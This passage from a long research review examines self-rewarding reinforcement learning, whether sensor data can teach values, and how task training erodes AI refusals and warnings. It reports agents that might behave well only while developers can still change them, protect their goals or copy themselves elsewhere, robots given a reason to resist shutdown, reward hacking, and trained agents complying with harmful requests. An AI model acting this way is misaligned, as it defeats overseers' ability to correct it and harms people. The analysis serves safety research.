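where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance and G measures how undecided the model is at the start. Ding simulated this process with λ = 0.1 and a 62% preference for one answer on each problem, and the transition came at about 536 problems. In runs well above that number, the self-reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. Halving λ more than quadruples the critical number.

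Ding tested the cause more directly in a small neural network, whose task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, built so that any push common to all inputs cancelled out, never collapsed. Adding a common push back made it collapse. Ding also tried to forecast collapse from networks that had trained briefly on correct answers and had not yet started rewarding themselves, but the forecasts were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

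The theory does fit one of Shafayat and colleagues' results. When they trained the model on only the easiest third of their competition problems, on which it was already fairly sure, it improved through three passes over the data without collapsing. That third still contained several thousand problems, so the number of problems alone does not determine whether a model collapses.

### When wrong votes cancel

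Majority voting also works better than the single-question formula predicts. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) asked why so many wrong votes do so little damage at first. They computed two updates to the model from the same attempts at the same problems, one using majority votes and the other using the answer key. They compared the updates using the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After correcting for the random choice of problems, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for all five models tested.

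This happens because each update combines many problems. In the models measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers at ordinary batch sizes. A wrong vote matters only if other wrong votes push the model in the same direction. Across 256 problems, unrelated errors of equal size add up to about 16 times one error (the square root of 256), while a push shared by all the problems adds up to 256 times. The model's errors were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards, while the correct signals were more closely related.

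Wilson and colleagues corrupted the answer key in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Flipping a fraction ε of the rewards at random shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its original size without changing its direction, and the measured direction did not change even at 30%. They then flipped rewards by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and favoured the shortest wrong ones. At 20%, the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction fell to 0.29. At about 30% it was negative, so training would have moved the model away from the correct direction.

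The question with the 50% wrong answer follows the formula if the model trains on it alone, but training on the other problems in a large mixed batch may correct the answer. Wilson and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters by majority vote and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. Of 66 problems whose most common answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

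Training with an answer key gave better results than training on the model's own majority vote. On a benchmark of 500 maths problems, the share for which the model's most common answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with the key. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26 with the key. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently.

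These measurements cover a period when other self-trained models were also still improving. The twenty updates used 256 problems each, about 5,100 in total, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors built up slightly faster over nine updates than unrelated errors would. A shared bias of the kind Ding describes could therefore grow later, although nobody has followed one model through both stages with these measurements.

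### Making self-rewards more stable

Several methods delay collapse by making the reward depend less on the model's latest answers. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model before training began and kept them fixed. The model could not change its targets during training, and it reached about the same accuracy without collapsing.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, reward a model's answers to a question when they match its majority answer to a reworded version, and vice versa. In another version of the method, the majority answer comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. With reworded questions, one model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.7% on grade-school problems, compared with 87.3% when trained on true answers. On harder problems it scored slightly lower, at 81.2% against 82.6%. Before training, the model had solved 28% of the grade-school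 problems and 72% of the harder ones, so much of the gain on the grade-school test probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

A self-reward can also depend on the intermediate steps, not just the final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* describes a reward for attempts whose intermediate steps already point to the answer they end with, a pattern more common in correct solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this reward scored 51.2% on a maths benchmark, compared with 51.8% when the reward used the true answers.

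Another way to prevent collapse is to reward rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong this bonus must be. They also proved that a term that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among a model's attempts but cannot move it ahead of a more common wrong one. In their test on maths problems, the bonus made the model more likely to find the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to give it on a single attempt.

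Preparing the model beforehand can help as much as changing the reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. With this outside knowledge, the model improved when it rewarded itself by majority vote, which had failed before. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect.

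### When an outside check is needed

A model can improve without an outside check when training is short, the problems are few or familiar, and its errors differ from one problem to the next. He and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on the 40 problems of a maths competition, and it improved on those problems and on another competition without collapsing. In a more extreme test, they trained it on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model learned those wrong answers but still improved on other problems.

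Checking a model against a few known answers makes longer training runs safer. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, an answer key for 1% of the problems, about 170 of them, was enough to tell when to stop training. The answer key is also an outside check, but it is used to measure the model's performance instead of to reward it.

A model's own judgment is sometimes a good enough check if judging is much easier than solving. In experiments by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers into an expression that reaches a target and then judged their own results. The judgments became less accurate early in training but recovered, and true performance kept rising. But when the other model graded its own arithmetic, its approval of its answers rose while its accuracy stayed flat, so a task that is easy to check in principle does not guarantee that a model will check it reliably.

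A model needs an outside signal when it trains for a long time on many new problems, especially in a subject it knows poorly. It also needs one to correct errors that recur across problems, such as a widespread misconception, because more votes only confirm them. The signal can be partial. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each attempt into a short program, ran it, and gave extra votes to attempts whose answer matched the result. If five attempts give the same wrong answer and four give the right one, doubling the votes of those four makes the right answer win, eight to five. On competition problems, a small maths model scored 20.8% with these weighted votes and 15.8% with plain ones. The gain on an easier benchmark was under two points. The second model can still misread a problem and write a program that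 confirms a wrong answer.

All these experiments scored models on tasks, mostly in maths and code, and none tested whether a model's values changed. A sound outside check helps keep task accuracy from drifting because it depends on whether the answer is right, does not share the model's errors, and favours the right answer at every update as long as the model still produces it.

The formula gives no such protection to anything the check does not score, because two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities. Suppose a model writes programs that pass every test but describes them misleadingly nine times out of ten. A reward for passing the tests leaves those odds at nine to one. In real training the odds can shift, because updates on one problem change the answers to others, and the reward would stay the same if they did. Models trained by the Absolute Zero method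 lost some of their safety behaviour even though a code executor checked their answers throughout training.

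## Whether sensor readings and outcomes carry information about values

A code executor returns only the results of running a program. A system that works among people receives much more, including camera images, heart rates, sales figures and complaints, and this information might correct its values as well as its beliefs. However, the best-known arguments for connecting machines to the world are about the meaning of words, not about values.

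### What grounding does for words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols that the learner does not understand. Harnad proposes tying a basic set of symbols to perception. A system would learn which features of its sensory input distinguish categories, name those categories, and combine the names into new symbols. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra the first time they see one if they have been told that a zebra is "a horse with stripes".

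Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply a related argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by undersea telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that a learner cannot recover this relation from form alone.

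Later experiments suggest that text contains more information about the world than this argument implies. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that the relationships between colour words inside text-only models partly match how similar the colours look to people. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, estimated the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activations of language models. Text reflects some of the world's structure because people write about the world they live in.

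Whichever side is right, the dispute is about what words refer to. A torturer and an anaesthetist both know what "pain" refers to, and they use that knowledge for opposite purposes. A system needs the same knowledge to follow an instruction not to cause pain. Grounding of Harnad's kind can therefore keep the system from misapplying that instruction, but it does not give the system a reason to follow it.

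### Rewards built from measurements

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want to ground a system's goals as well as its words. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's plan without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert would undervalue. For example, human raters might have marked down a move played in 2016 by AlphaGo, a Go program that Silver helped to build. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reports that expert commentators took the move for a mistake and that it later proved a key to winning.

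Silver and Sutton would instead compute rewards from the consequences of an agent's actions. Heart rate and sleep could provide the reward for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change. They also list profit, likes, hunger, power and pleasure or pain as usable signals. People can supply such signals too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who reads the recipe can only predict it.

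They accept that an agent maximising one fixed number would be hard to steer towards whatever its users want. Their solution is a two-level optimisation, in which user feedback adjusts which quantities count. In a simple version, k measured quantities m₁ to mₖ enter the reward with adjustable weights:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

At the lower level, the agent learns whatever policy earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, another process changes the weights to make users more satisfied with the results. A user who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on resting heart rate and daily steps. If the user then complains of anxiety, the weights change to account for it. A small amount of feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton's own sketch is more flexible than a weighted sum, because the reward could come from a neural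 network that takes as input all the agent's interactions with the user and the environment.

In a 2025 podcast interview, the mathematician Hannah Fry pointed out to Silver that an agent told to minimise a resting heart rate could bring it to zero. He replied that people's feedback would change the mix of quantities the agent was optimising, though he did not claim to have the answers. In their paper, Silver and Sutton respond similarly to Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, arguing that signs of human concern would modify the reward before the machine consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. They add that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

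Users choose the weights on the measurements in this scheme, so any protection against value drift has to come from their feedback. Whatever the weights, a reward built from heart rate, sleep and step count is unaffected by dishonesty that leaves those numbers unchanged, just as a reward for passing tests is unaffected by dishonesty that leaves the test results unchanged. If a health assistant lies about the side effects of a supplement and the user believes the lie, the user's feedback will not correct it either.

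### Byrnes's objection

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience. But he argues that their proposal does not solve the alignment problem, which he defines as working out what code, reward and training environment would make a system care about a chosen thing.

His main objection is to the choice of weights. If a sufficiently capable agent would do something terrible to maximise any weighted combination of 100 measured quantities, then no method of choosing the weights helps. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness might do best by forcing the user to exercise. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give the agent a reason to hide them.

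Developers could respond to each failure by editing the reward and retraining. Byrnes agrees that this works today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the developers' intervention and avoid it by behaving well while they can still change the agent.

Problems can arise even when the reward is right. Many reinforcement learning agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, because the real reward arrives only after they have acted. The estimate can differ from the reward in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but the person currently judges it a bad idea, partly because taking it would change what they want. People generally approve of that refusal, but developers would not want an agent to protect its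 current goals from them in the same way. Correcting the estimate afterwards would be too late if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one participant suggested that reward hacking might limit capabilities so much that developers would have to solve it before they could build extremely powerful agents. Another thought developers could fix it in nearly every situation they tested and still see it return in extreme ones. A third proposed that training might produce habits and aversions, as it seems to in people, rather than a deliberate pursuit of reward. Byrnes replied that this makes little difference, since an agent can just as easily be callous out of habit.

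The participants also disagreed about where human concern for others comes from. One argued that an agent's own reinforcement learning can only teach it to care about its reward, so concern for the outside world has to come from another process, such as evolution or imitation. Byrnes thinks evolution instilled much of this concern through the brain's reward function, for example by making it rewarding to be liked. He therefore thinks a reward function that produces compassion probably exists, but that nobody knows how to write it. Another critic worried that human-like drives would not be enough, because later generations of people could correct the mistakes of earlier ones, while a powerful AI's mistakes might be permanent.

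Byrnes predicts but does not prove that every combination would be dangerous in a very capable agent. A neural network that reads everything the agent observes could also represent a far better reward than any weighted sum of 100 numbers. But the network would still have to learn that reward from users' feedback, and Silver and Sutton do not show that it would learn a safe one, or that it would do so before the agent learned to influence the users.

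### Training in a world built for the purpose

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, with a reward set by the person training the model. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns without pre-training or human data "in a world built to teach it". Google Cloud (2026) says in an announcement that it expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics. In *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), Lightspeed, another investor, praises Silver's careful thinking about how to release such systems, but the page describes no method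 for giving them particular values.

If the built world is a simulation, developers can watch how agents treat one another before the agents affect anyone outside it. This could expose crude failures with few resources. It would not expose the agent Byrnes describes, which behaves well as long as developers can still change it, because its record would look the same as a well-meaning agent's.

Good behaviour learned in a simulator may also fail to carry over to a more complicated world. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises Sutton's current view that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. Simulated trials can also run much faster than real ones, which would remove a safety benefit that Sutton and Silver had claimed for physical experience. They pointed out that real trials, such as those for a new drug, take time and so may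 slow an AI's self-improvement.

### What a record of outcomes leaves open

A short calculation shows why observing consequences is not enough to learn what people want. Let R be a reward function that describes one person's wishes, and suppose that a robot has a record of states s and actions a. If the person chose the actions, the probability of the record is

P(record | R) = P(s₀ | R) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, R) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

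Here s₀ is the first state in the record, π is the person's way of choosing actions, T is the probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and Π multiplies over all the steps. T does not depend on R, because a cup falls the same way whether or not anyone wants it to break.

Now suppose that the robot chooses the actions itself, in an empty room whose starting state nobody arranged. Neither of the other factors depends on the person's wishes any longer, so every possible R gives the record the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the robot's beliefs about R do not change. If it drops 1,000 cups onto a stone floor and 990 break, it can predict the next drop very well, but it has learned nothing about whether the owner wants the cups whole, and more drops would not help.

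The result assumes that the robot starts with no beliefs linking people's wishes to how objects behave, and that nobody else is present. If the owner runs in shouting after the third cup, the record contains a human action, and that action does depend on R. Sensors can therefore pick up information about values, but the information comes from people's behaviour.

David Hume described the philosophical version of this gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then move, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. He asked how the second kind of statement could follow from the first when the two are entirely different. In an everyday example from Byrnes, an observer with no social instincts sees a man queue for ice cream and learns that the queue leads to ice cream. The observer will want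 to join the queue only if they already want ice cream.

Some philosophers think the gap between facts and values can be bridged. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), John Searle started from the fact that Jones had said "I promise to pay you five dollars" and argued that Jones ought to pay. Critics reply that the argument works only for those who already accept the practice of promising. Even if Searle is right, his starting fact concerns a human institution, which a robot cannot discover through physical experiments such as dropping cups. A system could also conclude that Jones ought to pay without being motivated to pay its own debts.

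Facts can still change how people apply the values they have. Many doctors once operated on newborn babies with very little pain relief, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. In a 1987 trial by Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, premature babies who received the painkiller fentanyl during surgery had much smaller hormonal stress responses than those who did not. The result helped to change practice because doctors already wanted to spare their patients pain. An AI system with the same aim could use such measurements to decide how to treat patients, but the measurements alone would not give a system that aim.

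### Reading wishes from behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot determine people's values only by watching what they do. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to recover both R and p from it.

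Someone who loses nine chess games out of ten may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or have no preference and move out of habit. Each explanation combines a different reward with a different planner, and all three fit every game. Watching more games does not help, because all three would still fit even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible position.

Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this fails when inferring a person's wishes from her behaviour, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does, which takes a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code to write down. Another is that she ignores her wishes altogether. Any explanation also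 has a mirror image, only slightly longer to describe, in which she wants the opposite of everything in the original and consistently acts against those wishes.

People understand one another anyway because they share assumptions, for example that someone who cries out and pulls a hand away from a stove did not want to be burned. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a system has to get them from a source other than the observed behaviour. Silver and Sutton's scheme also relies on one, since it treats reported satisfaction as evidence that things are going well for the user.

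### A room that somebody has already arranged

The strongest case for learning values from physical data comes from the remaining factor in the formula, the probability of the starting state. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a robot usually begins work in a place where people have long been acting on their wishes, so its surroundings contain information about those wishes even if it never sees anyone act.

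Their main example is a robot told to reach a door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the instructions do not mention it. The vase is still intact, although a person has been using the room. The robot can consider what that person might have done under each possible reward function and work out which ones would probably have led to the room as it is now.

Suppose the person has crossed the room five times. Someone who did not care about the vase would walk around it by chance on a quarter of crossings, and someone who did care would do so on 98%. The vase would survive all five crossings with probability 0.25⁵ (about 0.1%) if the person did not care and 0.98⁵ (about 90%) if they did. If the robot began with even odds and sees the vase intact, it should now put the odds that the person cares at more than 900 to 1. It would go around the vase without an instruction, a demonstration or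 a reward for doing so.

The method can reveal goals as well as things to avoid. In another simulated test, the robot started near a basket that already held some apples. It inferred that the person wanted apples there and collected more.

To make this inference, the robot has to know how its environment works, roughly how long the person has been acting in it, and which features of the room might matter. If the person has crossed the room once instead of five times, the odds are only about 4 to 1. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody would have passed, it survives under either hypothesis and the robot learns nothing. Shah and colleagues included such a case, and their method failed to protect the vase.

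The robot also has to assume that the person's actions tend to serve their wishes. If it assumed the opposite, the same intact vase would be equally strong evidence that the person wanted it broken. Shah and colleagues assumed that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

Even when the assumption holds, the state of a place reflects the wishes of those who had the power to arrange it. A building with stairs and no ramp may show that its owner wanted to save money, but not that wheelchair users are content to stay outside. Some features reflect no one's wishes, as when a river's pollution is an unwanted side effect of many separate decisions.

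A room is also less reliable evidence of its owner's values when AI systems have arranged part of it. Suppose a household robot wrongly learns that its owner wants the curtains closed, and closes them every day for a year while the owner is out. A replacement robot that attributes the state of the room to the owner will learn the same error. Although the room is physically outside both robots, it no longer provides evidence independent of their mistakes. To avoid this, the replacement would need to know which parts of the room the first robot had changed.

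### Machines with needs of their own

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose that a machine could get values from having something to lose. Living things keep temperature, energy and other conditions within the limits they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect threats to its body and act to preserve itself. They think this could give it an equivalent of feelings and make its behaviour more adaptable.

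Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already given a mathematical form to the link between bodily needs and reward. Let D be the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

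If a robot's ideal battery level is 80% and it charges from 30% to 60%, D, the gap between its actual and ideal levels, falls from 50 to 20 and the reward is 30. This reward is anchored to the real world, but it measures only the robot's own condition, so the robot would earn the same 30 points if it unplugged a patient's ventilator to use the socket.

Man and Damasio recognise that a robot's stake in its own survival does not make it considerate, and they suggest linking its feelings to those of others. The formula would then need a term for another person's distance from a good state. A designer would have to decide whose states count, how much they count, and how to measure them, because the robot's body does not determine any of this. Measurement would be difficult because people's needs are much harder to describe than a robot's need for battery charge. Giving a machine a need to keep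 itself running may also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

### What human text adds

Writing is a form of human behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to it too. People flatter, boast and lie in text, so a reader has to assume something about their motives. But text also contains reasons, regrets, excuses and judgements about actions that nobody took. A single sentence can reveal that a cup belonged to the owner's grandmother, which a system could not learn from any number of broken cups. Text also describes the assumptions people use to interpret one another, including what counts as a mistake or a joke, though a system still has to decide to rely on those descriptions.

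Text is a biased record too. People who write a lot influence it more than people who write little, and infants and animals contribute nothing. What people write about their values also only loosely matches how they act. Physical measurements can fill some of these gaps, as the trial on newborns did. The two kinds of evidence work best together because text indicates which outcomes people care about and measurements show whether those outcomes occurred.

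Another advantage of text is that language models learn behaviour directly from it. During pre-training, a model that sees a person's next word becomes more likely to produce that word in the same context, which Byrnes points out turns an observation directly into behaviour. A model trained on many examples of people being considerate will tend to write as a considerate person would, although it learns from examples of cruelty in the same way. A reinforcement learning agent that watches considerate people learns to predict them, but will imitate them only if its reward makes that worthwhile. Byrnes therefore accepts a chat model's kindness as some evidence that the model is not secretly callous, but expects that evidence to weaken as more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning.

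An agent trained as Huang and Lin describe, without human text or examples, would not have this starting point. It might invent a language whose words were firmly connected to the objects in its world and described whatever had mattered for its rewards. Any concern for people would have to come from the reward its developers wrote or from people who took part in its training.

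## What task training does to safety behaviour that the reward ignores

Developers usually build AI agents from a model that has already learned from human text and feedback to warn people about risks and decline harmful requests. They then train it on tasks, with a reward that depends only on the result. Warnings and refusals are not part of that reward, but training can still remove them, either because they lower the reward or because an update meant to change other behaviour overwrites them.

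### When a habit costs reward

Suppose a coding agent warns its user before deleting files 90% of the time. Warnings sometimes delay the job, so attempts that include one earn 0.1 less reward on average. If β is 0.05, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of a warning by e^(−0.1/0.05), or about 0.135. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, so the agent warns about 55% of the time. If this model becomes the reference model for another round with the same reward gap and β, the rate drops to 14%, and then to 2% after a third round.

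How much of the habit survives depends on how much it lowers the reward, divided by β, the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, the agent would still warn its user 88% of the time, but such a strong penalty would also limit what it learns about the task. With β at 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, the warnings would almost disappear in one round.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a general limit on this kind of loss:

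|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

Here s is the probability that a given way of answering is safe, w is e^(reward/β), and both the covariance and the average are computed under the reference model. If safe and unsafe answers earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. In the file-deletion example, the right-hand side is 0.078/0.222, or 0.35, which equals the drop in safety from 90% to 55%.

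Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the change, which depends only on how far training has moved the model. For the same example, the limit is 117 percentage points, which rules nothing out because no rate can change by more than 100.

### When a habit costs nothing

The formula predicts that a habit will survive if it does not reduce reward, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one task can still change the habit. In a simplified example, a model refuses 95% of harmful coding requests, which is a log-odds of about 2.9. Training on ordinary coding tasks then adds 6 to the log-odds that it starts work immediately. If a harmful coding request shares a third of the internal features that the update acts on, the log-odds of refusing it fall by 2, and the refusal rate drops to 72%. This happens even though training included no harmful requests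 and no refusal lost reward. The KL penalty would not reflect the change either, since the training code normally computes it only on the training prompts.

The most dramatic evidence of such spreading comes from training on deliberately harmful data. Models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it about everyday photographs unrelated to the training data. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question for misalignment, from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 1 before fine-tuning and 71 after.

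The average was only 41 on questions without images. When Gulati and Raval allowed the training to change fewer parameters, the text-only score stayed near 1 while the score on images still rose sharply. A developer who tested a camera-equipped agent only on text could therefore miss the damage. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. The training answers were themselves harmful, so these results do not show that ordinary tasks have the same effect.

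### Robots that learn only safe tasks

Robot training offers a test case in which the training data is harmless. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller made by training a vision and language model to output movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLAs hold back when a familiar movement becomes dangerous. Its simulated scenes come in matched safe and dangerous versions that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on either a tray or a stove.

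Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks. As the models became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The strongest model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation.

A repeat of the test used π0 on a real Franka arm, with five families of tasks and 100 trials for each instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for a baby, the power strip was disconnected and the cigarette was unlit. After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to the baby, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the dangerous ones.

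A robot that cannot yet grip a fork cannot push it into a socket, so the hazard rate has to rise as the robot gains skill unless some constraint prevents it. The rise therefore does not mean that the arm's values had become worse. These controllers had no such constraint to begin with. They output only movements, so they cannot decline in words, and no demonstration had shown them stopping. The experiment shows that learning safe tasks does not add the constraint.

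What the underlying models had learned from text did not make the controllers behave safely either. Chen and colleagues showed the scenes to a separate vision-language model, which flagged every electrical and fire hazard but let the robot throw away valuables. Models of this kind can evidently recognise many of the dangers. But this model was not part of the controllers, so its success does not prove that the controllers' own models had the same knowledge and failed to use it.

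A low hazard rate can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues recorded how often a controller reached the point just before an irreversible step, such as holding an object at the opening of a socket. In simulation, π0 got that far in 61% of the dangerous tasks, almost twice as often as it finished them. In many of the tasks where no accident happened, therefore, the reason was that π0's grip or aim failed.

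Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found a more extreme case. They added harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick, and compared the results with those for harmless reasons of similar length. The controller π0.5 completed at least 95% of the tasks with either kind of reason. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 runs, even with harmless reasons, because it had trained on one fixed instruction per task and could not handle an extra sentence. A test with only harmful reasons would have made this failure look like perfect safety.

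Training on examples of refusal did constrain behaviour. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm starts a dangerous task, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. On the real arm, the completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the rate for safe tasks was 47.4%. In simulation, π0's rate on dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4%.

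The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in scenes where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded nearly alike, such as handing objects to a baby. Failures involving obvious hazards like sockets and stoves almost disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal training can teach surface cues instead of an understanding of the risk. Their refusal examples also came from the same kinds of scene as the tests, so the 0.4% is weak evidence of how the arm would treat an unfamiliar hazard.

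### Whether the robot still represents what it is doing

A controller can follow a rule against handing knives to babies only if its internal state distinguishes handing over a knife from handing over a toy. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured whether robot training preserves such distinctions. At several points while π0 was learning new tasks, they took activations from a middle layer and trained a small network to match them to the instructions the robot was following. They scored the matches on tasks left out of the small network's training.

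Before the new training, the matches were right 62.74% of the time. Accuracy dropped sharply early on, partly recovered, then declined again. Over the same period, the robot's success on familiar tasks rose almost without interruption, so a developer who watched only those tasks would have seen steady progress. Its success on altered versions of the tasks rose and then fell, and its rank order closely followed that of the matching accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.943).

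The correlation covers only six checkpoints and cannot establish a cause by itself. However, when Xu and colleagues added a training term that tied the activations to a fixed text encoder, success improved on both familiar and altered tasks. They measured the meaning of tasks, not values, but the result matters for values because the controller's understanding of instructions weakened even though every training example linked an instruction to camera images and movements.

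To look for harmful intent, Karne and Balaji trained probes to separate instructions with harmful reasons from those with harmless ones. The probes worked almost perfectly on the language and vision-language models that the two controllers were built from, but less well on the controllers themselves. Where the harm was only implied, the probes' scores fell by 0.20 for one controller and 0.27 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes may have relied partly on vocabulary, because a simple count of words scored almost as well on the original models. The controllers may also still contain the information in a form that such simple probes cannot detect.

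### Models that practise on their own problems

Loss of safety behaviour is easier to see in software agents, because many of them refuse harmful requests before training starts. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) checked the safety of agents before and after they improved through their own activity. They considered changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

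Absolute Zero trains a model on problems the model writes itself, with rewards based on code checks. The four tested systems trained this way all became less safe on every test.

| Starting model | Safe answers, 400 harmful requests | Safe answers, about 21,000 requests | Refusals, 160 requests for malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
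| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and one afterwards. Some of the declines on the 400-request test are small enough to be chance, but the larger test shows the same pattern. Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps, tested two models every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The problems the models wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the decline fits overwriting better than a direct penalty on refusals.

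These starting models had little safety behaviour to lose. The general ones had not gone through chat training, and even the coding models refused only about a third of the requests for malicious code. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran Absolute Zero and another self-training method on three small chat models that initially refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and settled at 70–75% by step 500. A model with thorough safety training can therefore also lose a good deal of its safety behaviour, although these three still refused most requests.

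Shao and colleagues found a similar change in an agent that operates a computer through its screen and learns from a curriculum built around its own failures. On a set of risky computer tasks, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, but it fell on tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

Greater skill could explain part of the increase, as it could with the robots, but it does not explain the change in the agent's replies. In one case, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, while the trained one opened an image editor and began the work.

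### Refusals lost while the model stays the same

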